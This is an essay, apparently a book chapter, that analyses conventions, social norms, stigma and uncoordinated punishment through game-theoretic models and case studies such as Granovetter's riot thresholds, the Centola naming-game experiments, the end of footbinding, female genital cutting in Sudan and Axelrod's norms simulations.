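Nobody starts wearing the dress, because the first person would lose 3. If more than 60 percent were already wearing it, everyone else would join them, and each person would end up 2 better off than now. If the share stopped at 59 percent, the dress would be slightly worse than modern clothes and people would switch back. The same population can therefore keep wearing either one indefinitely. This is an assurance game with many players, and it supports Grace's claim that no prisoners' dilemma is involved, because nobody is tempted to switch back once everyone wears the dress.

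The philosopher Wayne Davis objects that fashions don't solve coordination problems, because people don't usually care how others dress. In the model, a woman in modern clothes gets 0 whatever anyone else wears, so she has no reason to want a neighbour in a bustle to change. Modern dress therefore fails Lewis's fourth clause. Sugden and Vanderschraaf would remove that clause, since many practices that look like conventions fail it. Their version fits clothes better, because people can keep one another from changing without caring what the others do.

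The model assumes that only people in Victorian dress can look odd. If people in modern clothes also look odd once bustles are common, and lose *sf*, then Victorian dress becomes worth wearing when *g* − *s*(1 − *f*) is greater than −*sf*. With the same numbers, the threshold falls from 60 percent to 30.

The value of *g* is the number most open to doubt. Victorian clothes could be heavy, hot and hard to wash, and plenty of people would choose jeans even if nobody stared. For them *g* is negative, and we don't need conventions to explain why they wear jeans. Grace's explanation covers only people who prefer the older style, and they may be a minority. She calls the force of what is "not done" "a very general-purpose mechanism", and it is general in that it doesn't depend on whether the behaviour is good or bad.

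### Hiding an unusual taste

The model assumes that looking odd is unpleasant. In *A Theory of Conformity*, Bernheim (1994) offers a possible reason. In his theory, people care about their standing as well as about what they enjoy. Their standing depends on what others think their tastes are, which others can judge only from their actions. People all follow their own tastes when standing matters little, but when it matters enough, many people with different tastes follow one rigid standard.

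People may conform fully rather than each move a little towards the middle. In an office where nearly everyone wears grey, some of the staff would enjoy a touch of colour but wear grey so as not to seem eccentric. A man who arrives in a pale pink tie then looks more unusual than he is, because colleagues with mildly colourful tastes are all in grey and only people with stronger ones would be expected to wear colour. He loses a lot of standing for a small departure, so he would do better to wear grey unless he likes pink enough to accept the loss.

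A costume party removes this penalty. The invitation gives every guest a reason to dress up, whatever her taste, so the others can infer very little about a woman from her bustle. The original model has a simpler explanation, that most people at the party are in costume and *f* is close to 1. In Vanderschraaf's terms, the invitation works like a traffic light, as a shared signal that coordinates what the guests wear.

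These explanations make different predictions about someone who is the only passenger in costume on the bus to the party. Telling the other passengers where she is going would make her feel better if she worries about what they will conclude about her, but not if the odd look itself is the whole problem. Most people in her position would probably welcome a chance to mention the party, which suggests that Bernheim's explanation is at least partly right. His explanation also suggests a way to start a new fashion. If a museum gave free entry to visitors in period dress, the first people to wear it in the street could say they were saving the price of a ticket.

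### One missing person in a crowd

So far everyone has needed the same share of others to act first. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) asks what happens when that share varies from person to person. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must do something before she will do it too. In the dress model, the threshold is 1 − *g*/*s*, or 60 percent. Someone who liked the dress twice as much, with a *g* of 4, would have a threshold of 20 percent, and someone whose *g* was greater than *s* would wear it even if no one else did.

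Granovetter imagines a hundred people in a square where a riot might break out. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins in, which brings in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all hundred are rioting.

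If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter imagines that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens in the second. Yet the only difference between the crowds is that one person is slightly more cautious.

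The general rule is simple. If *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

The process stops when the share who have joined equals the share willing to join at that level.

Sudden jumps can also happen without such a neat row of thresholds. Granovetter considers a case where a hundred people's thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, which measures how much the thresholds vary, is below about 12.2, at most about six people riot. Just above that figure, nearly all of them do, even though the average threshold is still 25.

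Chance can also decide whether a crowd riots. If crowds of a hundred form at random in a city where each threshold from 0 to 99 percent is equally common, 37 percent of them have no instigator, and another 14 percent have one instigator and nobody to follow him. Over half of the crowds therefore produce one rioter or none, although everybody in the city would riot if enough others did.

Observers can easily misread why something is "not done." A hundred people who would each wear a bustle if just one other person did will all stay in modern clothes, and they will look exactly like a hundred people who hate bustles. The threshold model doesn't give an observer a way to tell the two groups apart. It also doesn't explain where thresholds come from, a question Granovetter deliberately leaves aside.

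### Conventions made in the laboratory

In a 2015 experiment, Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli watched naming conventions form among players working in pairs. Both players saw a picture of a face, typed a name for it without conferring, and earned money if the names matched. When players met only a few fixed neighbours, different names became standard in different parts of the network. When they kept meeting new people from the whole group, the whole group settled on one name. *Synchronising institutions and value systems*, a modelling study of how opinions spread, cites this as evidence that a change in who meets whom can produce a shared convention without an institution to guide it. The study also warns against generalising from names to opinions. In its model, people who influence only those around them don't reach a shared opinion unless an institution helps.

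In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) used the naming game to find out how a minority can replace a convention. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Once everyone in a group was using the same name, the researchers planted a committed minority of players who always used a new one. In each of five pairs of groups, this minority was below 25 percent in one group and 25 percent or more in the other.

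The five smaller minorities, which made up at most 21 percent of their groups, all failed. On average, only 6 percent of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end, and players who switched to it tended to switch back. The five larger minorities all got most of the ordinary players to adopt the new name. Minorities of 25 to 27 percent converted between 72 and 100 percent of them, and a minority of 31 percent converted everybody. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more planted player than the one that failed.

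Players don't know how common each name is, because they see only their own encounters. If they knew that a quarter of partners used the new name, they should stick to the old one, which would match three times as often. Centola and colleagues found that players' choices fitted a model in which each person remembers about the last twelve encounters and picks whichever name would have done best in them. When a quarter of partners use the new name, about 5 percent of ordinary players will, by chance, have met it in at least half of their last twelve rounds. Some of them switch, which makes the new name more common, so more players meet it often enough to switch. When only a tenth of partners use it, the figure is about 0.05 percent, too few to start this process. In the model, the tipping point for a large population is 24.3 percent.

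These results are encouraging for determined minorities and for anyone who wants a convention to hold. The old names survived even though one person in five openly defied them. Such stability would be of little use where a single act harms everybody, as with the sulphate particles in the last section.

### Why a quarter is not a magic number

Centola and colleagues say they don't expect the threshold from their experiment, 25 percent of the population, to hold everywhere. Earlier estimates ranged from 10 percent, in simulations of language, to 30 or 40 percent, in studies of women in organisations.

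The tipping point in the experimenters' own model depends on how much people remember. If players recall only the last four rounds and a quarter of their partners use the new name, about 26 percent of players will have met it in at least half of those rounds, so a smaller minority could start a change. With memories of more than a hundred rounds, the tipping point is higher, though still well below half. Some bias towards the old name raises it only slightly. But the experimenters gave people no reason to love the old name, and emotional attachment to a real custom might be much stronger than the bias in the model.

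The dress example differs in a more basic way. Everyone responds to the share in the whole population, so nobody has the lucky run of encounters that starts change in the naming game. If a committed quarter of the population wore bustles every day, anyone else who joined them would still lose 1.75 in the original version. In the version where modern clothes can look odd too, a quarter would fall just short and a third would be enough. Even this assumes that everyone has the same tastes, and Granovetter's crowds show how much the outcome can depend on one person. The number of activists is of little use for predicting a tipping point unless one also knows what people gain from the change, what they lose by being in the minority, how much their tastes vary and whom they notice.

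The planted players had another advantage over real campaigners: they never gave up. Centola told Scientific American in *The 25% Revolution* that a movement at 24 percent sees very little effect, and its members cannot tell how close they are. They may well give up just before they would have succeeded.

In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli ran the naming game with groups of AI agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Each agent had a record of its own recent rounds but no view of the group. The groups still settled on shared names, and a committed minority could replace an established name with another. Groups also favoured some names over others even when the individual agents, tested beforehand, had shown no preference. As with Granovetter's crowds, the outcome would have been hard to predict from the members. The study is evidence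 that such conventions can form without human psychology, but we can't infer from it how large a committed minority would have to be to change a convention among people.

### Groups that stay stuck

In the naming experiment, the new name was no better than the old. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied the harder case in which a group gradually comes to prefer a new choice to the established one. Each person had to weigh the benefit of switching against the cost of not matching the others, much as in the dress example. A threshold model correctly predicted tipping and change in 96 percent of the experimental societies. The people who switched first tended to be more willing to take risks than the rest, and to dislike conformity more.

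That success supports threshold models, but the experimenters could set the benefits and costs themselves, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory. In a real town, nobody has a list of the residents' thresholds, and people who have never considered wearing a bustle may not know their own.

When participants chose the penalty for not conforming themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. In the dress example, if the penalty *s* were 3, others would follow once a third of people had changed, and if it were below 2, anybody could start the change alone. If residents choose a penalty of 5, they lock themselves into clothes that they all like less. In a summary of the research that The Living Library reposted, Andreoni and colleagues say that the wish to avoid the losses of the transition often holds back a beneficial change. Policies that help people reach a common understanding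 of the benefits can start it. In the dress example, people would need to learn that their neighbours like bustles too, and be able to count on the others having heard the same.

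## Social norms and stigma

Conventions depend on what people expect others to do. Social norms also depend on what people think others expect of them, and they often require something a person would rather not do. A woman who wears a bustle to the shops breaks a convention and may get odd looks, but hardly anyone will think she has wronged them. A man who pushes to the front of a queue breaks a social norm, and the others think he ought to have waited.

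### What makes a rule a social norm

Suppose the staff of an office share a kitchen, and the rule is that everyone washes their own mug. Under the definition Bicchieri gives in *The Rules We Live By*, this is a social norm if enough of the staff meet two conditions. The first, which she calls contingency, is that they know the rule exists and where it applies. It covers the office kitchen, for instance, but not a hotel room. The second is that they have a conditional preference for following it, which means that they would rather wash up than not, provided they hold two beliefs:

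- **Empirical expectations:** enough of their colleagues wash up.
- **Normative expectations:** enough of their colleagues think they ought to wash up. Some people need nothing more. Others comply only if they also believe that colleagues may punish them for a dirty mug, if only by grumbling, or reward them for a clean one.

The number of colleagues that counts as "enough" varies from person to person. A norm can also exist when nobody is following it. Suppose all the staff would wash up if they expected the others to, but the sink is already full, so they don't expect it. They still have the norm, but lack the expectations that would activate it. People sometimes go out of their way to avoid activating a norm. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers in Uganda, mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and be owed a favour.

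The same behaviour can be a convention in one place and a social norm in another. Bicchieri compares office workers who dress down on Fridays with members of a Los Angeles gang who wear its colours. An office worker in a suit is merely overdressed, while a gang member in the wrong clothes seems disloyal and can expect punishment.

Moral rules differ from both because people's commitment to them is unconditional, at least in principle. Most people wouldn't kill someone they disliked even if their neighbours had started doing so. Bicchieri concedes that the recollections of concentration camp survivors and SS officers show how fragile such commitments can be. Laws are written down and backed by formal penalties, but they may have little effect without a supporting norm. In some countries bribery is illegal and many people privately condemn it, yet it is widespread and tolerated.

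Kelly and Davis, in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, argue that Bicchieri's definition covers only some norms. In their view, someone who has fully absorbed a norm wants to follow it for its own sake and feels an urge to punish those who don't, whatever she expects of other people. By this standard, many moral rules are norms too. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters to anyone who wants to end a practice, because people who have absorbed a norm may keep following it after others stop.

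### How a norm changes the game

Bicchieri thinks social norms apply to mixed-motive games, such as the prisoners' dilemma, in which people's interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. Suppose two flatmates, Mina and Joe, each decide whether to clean their kitchen. Mina's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Before the norm | Joe cleans | Joe doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mina cleans | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
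| Mina doesn't | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mina and Joe are each better off leaving the mess, whatever the other does. Now suppose they have a norm of cleaning, and that guilt or the other's anger lowers a person's payoff by 3 if they leave the work to someone who does their share.

| With the norm | Joe cleans | Joe doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mina cleans | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Mina doesn't | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Joe cleans, Mina now does better by cleaning too, since she gets 3 instead of 2. If he doesn't, she still does better by leaving the mess, and she faces no penalty because the norm doesn't require her to clean for someone who won't. The prisoners' dilemma has become a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both clean and one in which neither does.

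In Bicchieri's formula, the charge is the loss that a violation causes the other person, multiplied by *k*, which measures how much the player cares about the norm. Joe loses 3 when Mina lets him clean alone, so a charge of 3 means that *k* is 1. To outweigh the 2 she would gain by taking advantage of him, the charge must be more than 2, so *k* must be above two thirds. If her *k* were one half, the charge would be only 1.5, and her payoffs would still be those of a prisoners' dilemma, even if Joe's were not.

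Even people who care about the norm need some confidence that others will follow it. With the payoffs in the second table, Mina should clean if she thinks Joe is more than 50% likely to clean. Bicchieri's own formula requires more confidence, because she assumes that people also dislike being the victim of a violation. Cleaning alone would then give Mina −3 instead of 0, and she should clean only if she thinks Joe is more than 80% likely to clean.

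This helps explain why cooperation can collapse quickly. In experiments where people play such games repeatedly, many cooperate at first but stop once they see others defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of a large group of thieves moving into an honest community. One thief would meet hostility, but if there are enough of them, the residents stop expecting honesty and see no reason to be honest themselves.

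Talking beforehand can raise confidence. In one set of experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, 69 percent of people cooperated when the group could talk first, compared with 34 percent when it couldn't. Cooperation was high only when people could discuss the game itself and publicly promise to cooperate. Nobody enforced these promises, so people presumably penalised themselves for breaking them.

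This sharpens the earlier doubt about Grace's claim that none of her cases involves a prisoners' dilemma. By Bicchieri's account, a social norm never starts out as an equilibrium of the game it is needed for. So where such a norm exists, Grace's claim would hold only for the game the norm has created. People who don't yet have the norm still face the game in the first table.

### From a bad act to a bad person

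Stigma is a judgement of the person and can last long after the act, whereas the charge that Mina pays is for one messy evening. In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman described it as an attribute so discrediting that others see its bearer as tainted. He observed that it also spreads to people close to the bearer, such as the child of a convict, and called this "courtesy stigma".

According to Bruce Link and Jo Phelan (2001), people stigmatise others when they label a difference, link it to a stereotype, separate "them" from "us", and then look down on and discriminate against those they have labelled. Link and Phelan add that stigmatising others requires power. Patients on a psychiatric ward may have unflattering names for the nurses, but they can't make it hard for a nurse to find a job or a flat.

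Stigma can deter people who see nothing wrong with an act, because what they lose depends on what others think. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, describe an example from the economist George Akerlof. If a norm forbids hiring people below the going wage, existing workers will refuse to train recruits hired for less, because doing so would damage their own reputations. An employer with no qualms about cutting wages may then find that cutting them isn't worthwhile.

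The severity of stigma also depends on what an act reveals about a person. Suppose 10 people in a town of 100 are callous, and only they do a certain thing. Anyone caught doing it must be callous. If 40 of the other 90 did it too, only one in five of those caught would be callous. An act can therefore become more shameful as it becomes rarer, because the people still doing it are more likely to be callous. This is similar to Bernheim's pink tie, except that the neighbours think worse of the person's character as well as finding his tastes odd.

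### Stigma, disgust and law

Grace attributes the rarity of bestiality to stigma. But most people find the idea disgusting, and many countries forbid the act, so it would probably be rare even without the stigma.

Law seems to matter least. West Germany removed its specific criminal ban on sex with animals in 1969, and Germany did not prohibit it again until 2013, under animal welfare law. There are no good statistics for the years in between, but the practice plainly did not become respectable.

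Disgust probably accounts for most of the stigma, since people who are disgusted by an act have a reason to condemn it even if they have no reputation to protect. Bicchieri suggests that the repugnance most people feel at incest may have an evolutionary origin, and something similar could be true here. But disgust and condemnation don't always go together. In 1993, Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked people in Brazil and the United States about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. Many people condemned him, but most of the students from the University of Pennsylvania did not, although the story was designed to disgust them.

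Disgust and moral objection keep most people from having sex with animals. Stigma can hold back the few who feel neither, but only if they fear discovery. Alfred Kinsey's surveys of American men, published in 1948, suggested that about 17 percent of those raised on farms had had sexual contact with an animal. His sample was far from random, so the true figure may have been much lower. If the practice was common on farms, privacy and opportunity are more likely explanations than farmers thinking it respectable.

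Bicchieri notes that people may publicly support a norm about private behaviour while many quietly break it. She suspects that such norms last longer than others because nobody sees how often people break them, and that they can decay quickly once people find out.

Grace seems right that there was no prisoners' dilemma here, even before any norm existed, because most people were never tempted. So this case, like the sand example, gives little evidence about whether people could hold back from an act that many of them would find profitable.

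### What disapproval did to smoking

Smoking is a harder test, because millions of people enjoyed it and found it difficult to stop. In the United States, about 42 percent of adults smoked in 1965 and about 12 percent in 2022. Over that period, many people came to see smoking as inconsiderate and smokers as weak-willed. Bicchieri uses smoking to illustrate how a norm can take hold. A group may happen to smoke little, then come to disapprove of smoking, and eventually members who once feared a reprimand don't smoke even when alone.

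The effect of stigma on smoking is difficult to separate from the effects of higher taxes, advertising bans, smoke-free workplaces and better knowledge of the risks. In 2006, Benjamin Alamar and Stanton Glantz tried to isolate it by comparing American states. They measured disapproval by asking where people thought smoking should be allowed, and took account of cigarette prices. When their index of disapproval was 10 percent higher, people bought about 3.7 percent fewer cigarettes. That would be a substantial effect, but low smoking rates may also cause some of the disapproval, since people in places with few smokers have less reason to tolerate smoke. The index also measured disapproval of smoking in particular places, which is milder than stigma against smokers.

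Stigma has harmed some of the people the campaign against smoking was meant to help. In a survey of New York smokers published in 2009, Jennifer Stuber and Sandro Galea found that about one in twelve had hidden their smoking from a doctor or other health worker, and so missed advice about how to quit. Alison Chapple and colleagues interviewed British patients with lung cancer in 2004 and found that many felt blamed for their illness. Even some who had never smoked felt this way, whereas a cigarette tax falls only on people who buy cigarettes.

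Stigma also tends to hurt people who have little power to resist it. Smokers in rich countries are now poorer on average than non-smokers, so contempt for smokers can easily add to contempt for the poor. Disapproval probably helped to reduce smoking, and the decline has saved a great many lives. But the evidence doesn't show that looking down on smokers was necessary. People could have disapproved of smoke in a restaurant without thinking less of the smoker.

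### How footbinding ended

For about a thousand years, many Chinese families crippled their daughters by binding their feet. Starting between the ages of about six and eight, a girl wore tight bandages that folded her toes under and forced the sole towards the heel. According to *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996), perhaps one girl in ten died as a result. Mothers who loved their daughters still bound their feet, and even some families who thought the practice useless felt obliged to continue it, because a girl with natural feet would struggle to find a good husband.

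The Manchu rulers of China tried to abolish footbinding in 1665, with severe penalties, and issued another edict in 1847. Both attempts failed, but the practice later ended within a generation. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, 99 percent of girls had bound feet in 1889, 94 percent in 1899, and none in 1919.

Mackie explains both why footbinding lasted so long and why it ended suddenly by treating it as a convention of the marriage market. Suppose binding causes a family 3 units of suffering, and a good marriage is worth 10 units. If a share *f* of suitable husbands' families insist on bound feet, a family that leaves its daughter's feet unbound loses 10*f* on average. Binding is therefore the better choice whenever *f* is above 30 percent. When everyone insists, a family that stops alone avoids the 3 units of suffering but loses 10, whereas if everyone stopped together,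 each family would avoid the suffering and lose nothing.

In 1874, missionaries founded a society that let families stop footbinding together. Its members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Because of the second promise, daughters could find husbands among the other members' sons, and families didn't have to wait for 70 percent of the country to change its mind. In the dress example, by contrast, a few people who all wear bustles still look odd to everyone else.

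Pledging families needed a large enough circle to find suitable matches. Local opposition ended the first societies Chinese reformers founded, in 1883 and 1895, but one founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Such a pledge is an explicit agreement, though no court enforced it. If Mackie is right, no court was needed, because a family whose daughters could marry without bound feet had no reason to break its promise.

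The societies also publicised the harms of footbinding and told people that foreigners disapproved, so it is hard to say how much the pledges achieved by themselves. These were also years of military defeat and revolution, and a new government banned the practice in 1912. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, who interviewed elderly women across rural China, argue instead that mothers bound young girls' feet to keep them sitting at spinning and other handwork, and stopped when factory-made cloth made this work less valuable. Their account fits regional differences better than a single marriage convention does, but Mackie's better explains why families who disliked the practice kept it up.

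### A test in Sudan

Mackie proposed that the same method could end female genital cutting, the removal of part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. In the most severe form, infibulation, the wound is also closed to leave only a small opening. Mackie argued that cutting resembled footbinding: it was nearly universal where it existed, women defended it and passed it on, and families thought it necessary for a proper marriage. He predicted that pledges would help to end it.

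In 1998, Mackie learned that some villages in Senegal had devised their own pledge to end female genital cutting without having heard of his article. He reported that the pledge had succeeded in one village, Malicounda, and that nearby villages were following. This was encouraging, though it is easier to count villages that make a public declaration than girls who are not cut afterwards.

If families want above all to do what their neighbours do, then either nearly all families in a village will cut their daughters or almost none will. Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and colleagues tested this prediction in *Female Genital Cutting Is Not a Social Coordination Norm* (2015), using data from 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Families there coloured a girl's feet with henna when she was cut, so the researchers could estimate cutting rates by looking at girls starting school instead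 of relying on what parents told them.

Some communities had low rates of cutting and some had high ones, but many were in between. They did not divide into two groups, and there was no sign of a threshold at which a village would tip. Families who cut their daughters lived alongside families who didn't. Efferson and colleagues concluded that parents' own values mattered more than a need to match their neighbours.

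Defenders of a social explanation have several replies. The village may be the wrong group to examine, since parents may care what relatives elsewhere think, or marry their daughters into other villages. The people whose approval matters may also be older women rather than future husbands. In parts of Senegal and the Gambia, cutting seems to matter less for marriage than for a girl's acceptance by older women who have been cut. Mackie later refined his theory in *Social Dynamics of Abandonment of Harmful Practices*, which describes the practice as a social norm supported by rewards and punishments.

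Social influence can also be strong when only some people comply. Suppose 20 percent of the families in a village will cut their daughters whatever others do, and 30 percent never will. The remaining half have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, as in Granovetter's crowds. Cutting then settles at 40 percent, which is the 20 percent who always would plus two fifths of the half who respond to others. We would expect the whole village to do the same thing only if people's thresholds were much more alike.

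This reply implies that families do influence one another, but that a determined minority could not tip the whole village into abandoning cutting. If a campaign persuaded a quarter of the committed families, 5 percent of the village, never to cut their daughters, the rate would fall from 40 percent to 30. Social influence would double the campaign's direct effect, but the rate would fall no further. Efferson and colleagues therefore seem to have shown that the simple coordination game is wrong for these communities, though not that parents there ignore what others think.

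Their results also suggest another way to bring about change, because where villagers already disagree about cutting, some of them can argue against it. In 2016, Vogt, Efferson and colleagues reported experiments in which people in Sudan watched a film about an extended family debating whether to cut its girls. Viewers came to think better of uncut girls, at least for a while. The experiments measured attitudes, so we don't know whether the films prevented any cutting.

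## Punishment without an authority

In the first section, shunning turned the prisoners' dilemma into an assurance game only because the table left out any loss to the person doing the shunning. Punishers usually lose something. An office worker who complains about a dirty mug may start an argument, and someone who stops dealing with a cheat loses whatever the dealings were worth. Without police to punish people, each person has a reason to leave it to somebody else.

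### Who will object to the queue-jumper?

Suppose a man pushes in at the front of a queue of ten people and delays each of them by a minute. If anyone objects, he will go to the back and all ten will get their minute back. But objecting is embarrassing and slightly risky, and each person would rather wait three extra minutes than do it. The ten minutes saved would outweigh that burden, but the objector would save only one of them herself, so everyone keeps quiet.

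A free rider enjoys a benefit without sharing the burden of providing it. Someone who pushes into a queue free rides on the people who wait their turn. The people behind him face a second-order free-rider problem, because each would like somebody to enforce the rule but would rather not be the one to do it. The threat of punishment may solve the original prisoners' dilemma, but it creates another one among the people who are supposed to punish.

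People could instead respond to a defector by no longer cooperating with the group. This takes no special effort, but it hurts the innocent as much as the guilty. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that in evolutionary models of the repeated prisoners' dilemma, cooperation is unlikely to succeed in groups of more than about ten unless the members are close relatives. A larger group seems to need someone to impose penalties aimed at the offender.

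### Axelrod's norms game

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this problem with a computer simulation. By his definition, a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and others often punish them when they don't. Unlike Bicchieri's, this definition refers only to behaviour.

In his norms game, each of twenty players gets four chances to defect, for example by cheating in an exam. Defecting gains a player 3 points and takes 1 from each of the others. Each chance comes with a known probability that any given player will see the defection. A player who sees it can punish the defector, which takes 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher.

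Each player has two traits. Boldness determines how high a risk of being seen she will accept when she defects, and vengefulness is the probability that she will punish a defection she sees. After each generation of play, the program copies the more successful strategies, drops the least successful, and makes a few random changes. The players don't calculate which strategy would be best. Axelrod thought of the process mainly as people imitating those who are doing better.

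One player in an early generation defected once, gained 3 points, and lost 9 when somebody punished him. He lost another 36 points from the others' 36 defections and 18 from punishing nine of them, and he finished on −60. If he had left the punishing to others, he would have finished on −42.

Axelrod ran the simulation five times, for 100 generations each. At first boldness fell sharply, because there were enough vengeful players that defectors lost many points to punishment. Vengefulness then declined too, since punishers lost points and gained nothing in return. Once hardly anyone was punishing, players could safely be bold again. By the end, only one of the five populations had anything like a norm against defecting. Two had very bold players who almost never punished, and Axelrod concluded that the others would end up the same way.

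### Punishing people who don't punish

As a remedy, Axelrod proposed a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish violators. His example is a 1930 lynching in Texas, in which a white mob burned down a courthouse to kill a black prisoner inside. When a man in the crowd said it was a shame, someone hit him in the mouth with a bottle and broke several of his teeth.

In the metanorms game, if a player sees a defection and ignores it, each player who notices may punish her. She loses 9 points each time, and the punisher loses 2. Axelrod assumed that players are just as vengeful towards people who fail to punish as towards the original defectors. Punishing a defector therefore protects a player from being punished herself. In all five simulations, vengefulness rose to a high level and boldness collapsed. Axelrod added that this works only if players start out vengeful enough.

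Nearly twenty years later, Galan and Izquierdo used much faster computers to run both games 1,000 times for up to a million generations (*Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, 2005). They confirmed that the norm nearly always collapses in the first game. In the metanorms game, the norm was in place in almost every run after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed over the long term.

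The norm fails partly because it deters defection so well. When players are very cautious, they defect only when hardly anyone is likely to see. Someone who sees such a defection and ignores it is also unlikely to be noticed, so she can keep the points she would lose by punishing. Forgiving players then do slightly better than vengeful ones, and vengefulness declines until defecting is worthwhile again. But when Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10, the norm survived in almost every run. Players defected a little more often, so they had more opportunities to catch one another failing to punish.

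The result also depends on extreme penalties. In a single round, a player can gain at most 3 points by defecting, but could lose up to 171 to people punishing her for it and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. People seldom mind this much when others fail to punish. You might complain to a colleague who arrives late for a meeting, but you probably wouldn't complain to everyone else who said nothing. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both the penalty for failing to punish and the points lost by imposing it to a tenth of Axelrod's figures, the norm collapsed quickly.

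The eventual collapse may not matter much, since no human norm has to last a million generations, but the sensitivity to the penalties is more troubling. These simulations suggest that metanorms can protect a norm if people are nearly as angry with bystanders as with offenders and can see what the bystanders do. Axelrod guessed that the two kinds of anger tend to go together, but he had no data on this.

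### A rule that helps nobody

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, analysed the same idea mathematically. One of their strategies, "moralist", is to obey a rule, punish people who break it, punish people who fail to punish the rule-breakers, and so on. Once moralists are common enough, nobody gains by behaving differently. This holds whatever the rule is for, which is why the title includes "or anything else".

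Suppose an office of twenty people requires everyone to wear a heavy iron hat on Mondays. The hat does nobody any good. Everyone must also snub anyone who comes in without the hat, and anyone who fails to snub someone they should have. Wearing the hat causes 2 units of discomfort, snubbing someone causes half a unit, and being snubbed causes 1 unit for each colleague who does it.

One Monday, a new clerk arrives without a hat. Ruth thinks the rule is ridiculous, but the other eighteen people obey and enforce it.

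| What Ruth does | Cost of the hat | Cost of snubbing the clerk | Cost of others' snubs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wears the hat and snubs the clerk | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Wears the hat but doesn't snub the clerk | 2 | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Leaves the hat off and doesn't snub the clerk | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

Ruth does best by wearing the hat and snubbing the clerk. Each of the others would make the same choice even if they all privately agreed with her. The rule survives because each person loses less by both obeying and enforcing it than by being punished for refusing. On an ordinary Monday each of them loses 2 units for nothing, but nobody snubs anybody, so the rule might look like a harmless tradition that everyone is happy with.

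The office could escape if enough people rebelled at once. If *v* of Ruth's nineteen colleagues stop wearing hats and stop snubbing people, she loses 2 + 0.5*v* by staying loyal and 19 − *v* by rebelling. Rebelling is better for her once at least twelve of the others have rebelled. The office workers would need some way to change together, as the Chinese families did when they pledged not to bind their daughters' feet.

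The example doesn't explain how anyone could have introduced the hats. A lone moralist in an office without the rule would suffer the discomfort of the hat and lose 9.5 units by snubbing all nineteen colleagues, who would presumably carry on as before. Moralists can keep a rule going once there are many of them, but they have great difficulty starting one.

### Making punishment cheaper

The second-order problem is less serious when punishing requires little sacrifice. Axelrod points out that avoiding someone can require none. If you know that a builder breaks his promises, you will hire someone else for your own sake, and this punishes him even if you have no wish to enforce a norm. Gossip often requires little sacrifice too, since warning a friend about the builder does the friend a favour and the builder isn't there to retaliate. Some people even enjoy punishing others, so doing it leaves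 them better off.

These sanctions have limits. A dishonest builder is hard to avoid if he is the only one in town, and a dishonest employer may be impossible to avoid. Gossip can also get people punished for things they didn't do.

Punishing also becomes less of a burden when there are few people to punish. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, use this to explain how punishment could survive in fairly large groups. Cooperating requires a sacrifice every time, but being willing to punish requires one only when there is an offence. Where nearly everyone behaves well, willingness to punish is almost no burden, so there is little pressure to give it up. Galan and Izquierdo's simulations suggest that even a little pressure can eventually lead people to give it up, though this may take a very long time.

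Another way to reduce the burden on each punisher is to share it. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) argue in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* that most models and experiments wrongly treat punishment as individual and automatic. According to the anthropological evidence they cite, people usually talk first, and punish only if most of the group thinks punishment is justified and likely to work.

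People also face much less risk when they confront an offender as a group. In the main calculations, each punisher's loss is inversely proportional to the square of the number of punishers. If one person acting alone would lose 18 units, three acting together would lose 2 each, and six would lose half a unit each. The total loss also falls, from 18 units to 6 and then to 3.

Their model uses groups of eighteen, whose members can first signal that they are willing to punish. Signalling lowers a person's payoff enough that bluffing isn't worthwhile. If enough others have signalled, the punishers cooperate and jointly punish anyone who doesn't. Otherwise they do neither, and their only loss is from signalling. In the queue, a woman might catch the eyes of two other people before she says anything. If they look away, she can stay quiet with little embarrassment.

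This doesn't eliminate second-order free riding. A punisher does better than a non-punisher only in a group that has exactly the number of punishers it needs, because there her withdrawal would end cooperation. If the group has more, she could leave the punishing to the others. The population in the model therefore settles into a mixture of punishers and free riders, but people are still better off on average than they would be without punishers.

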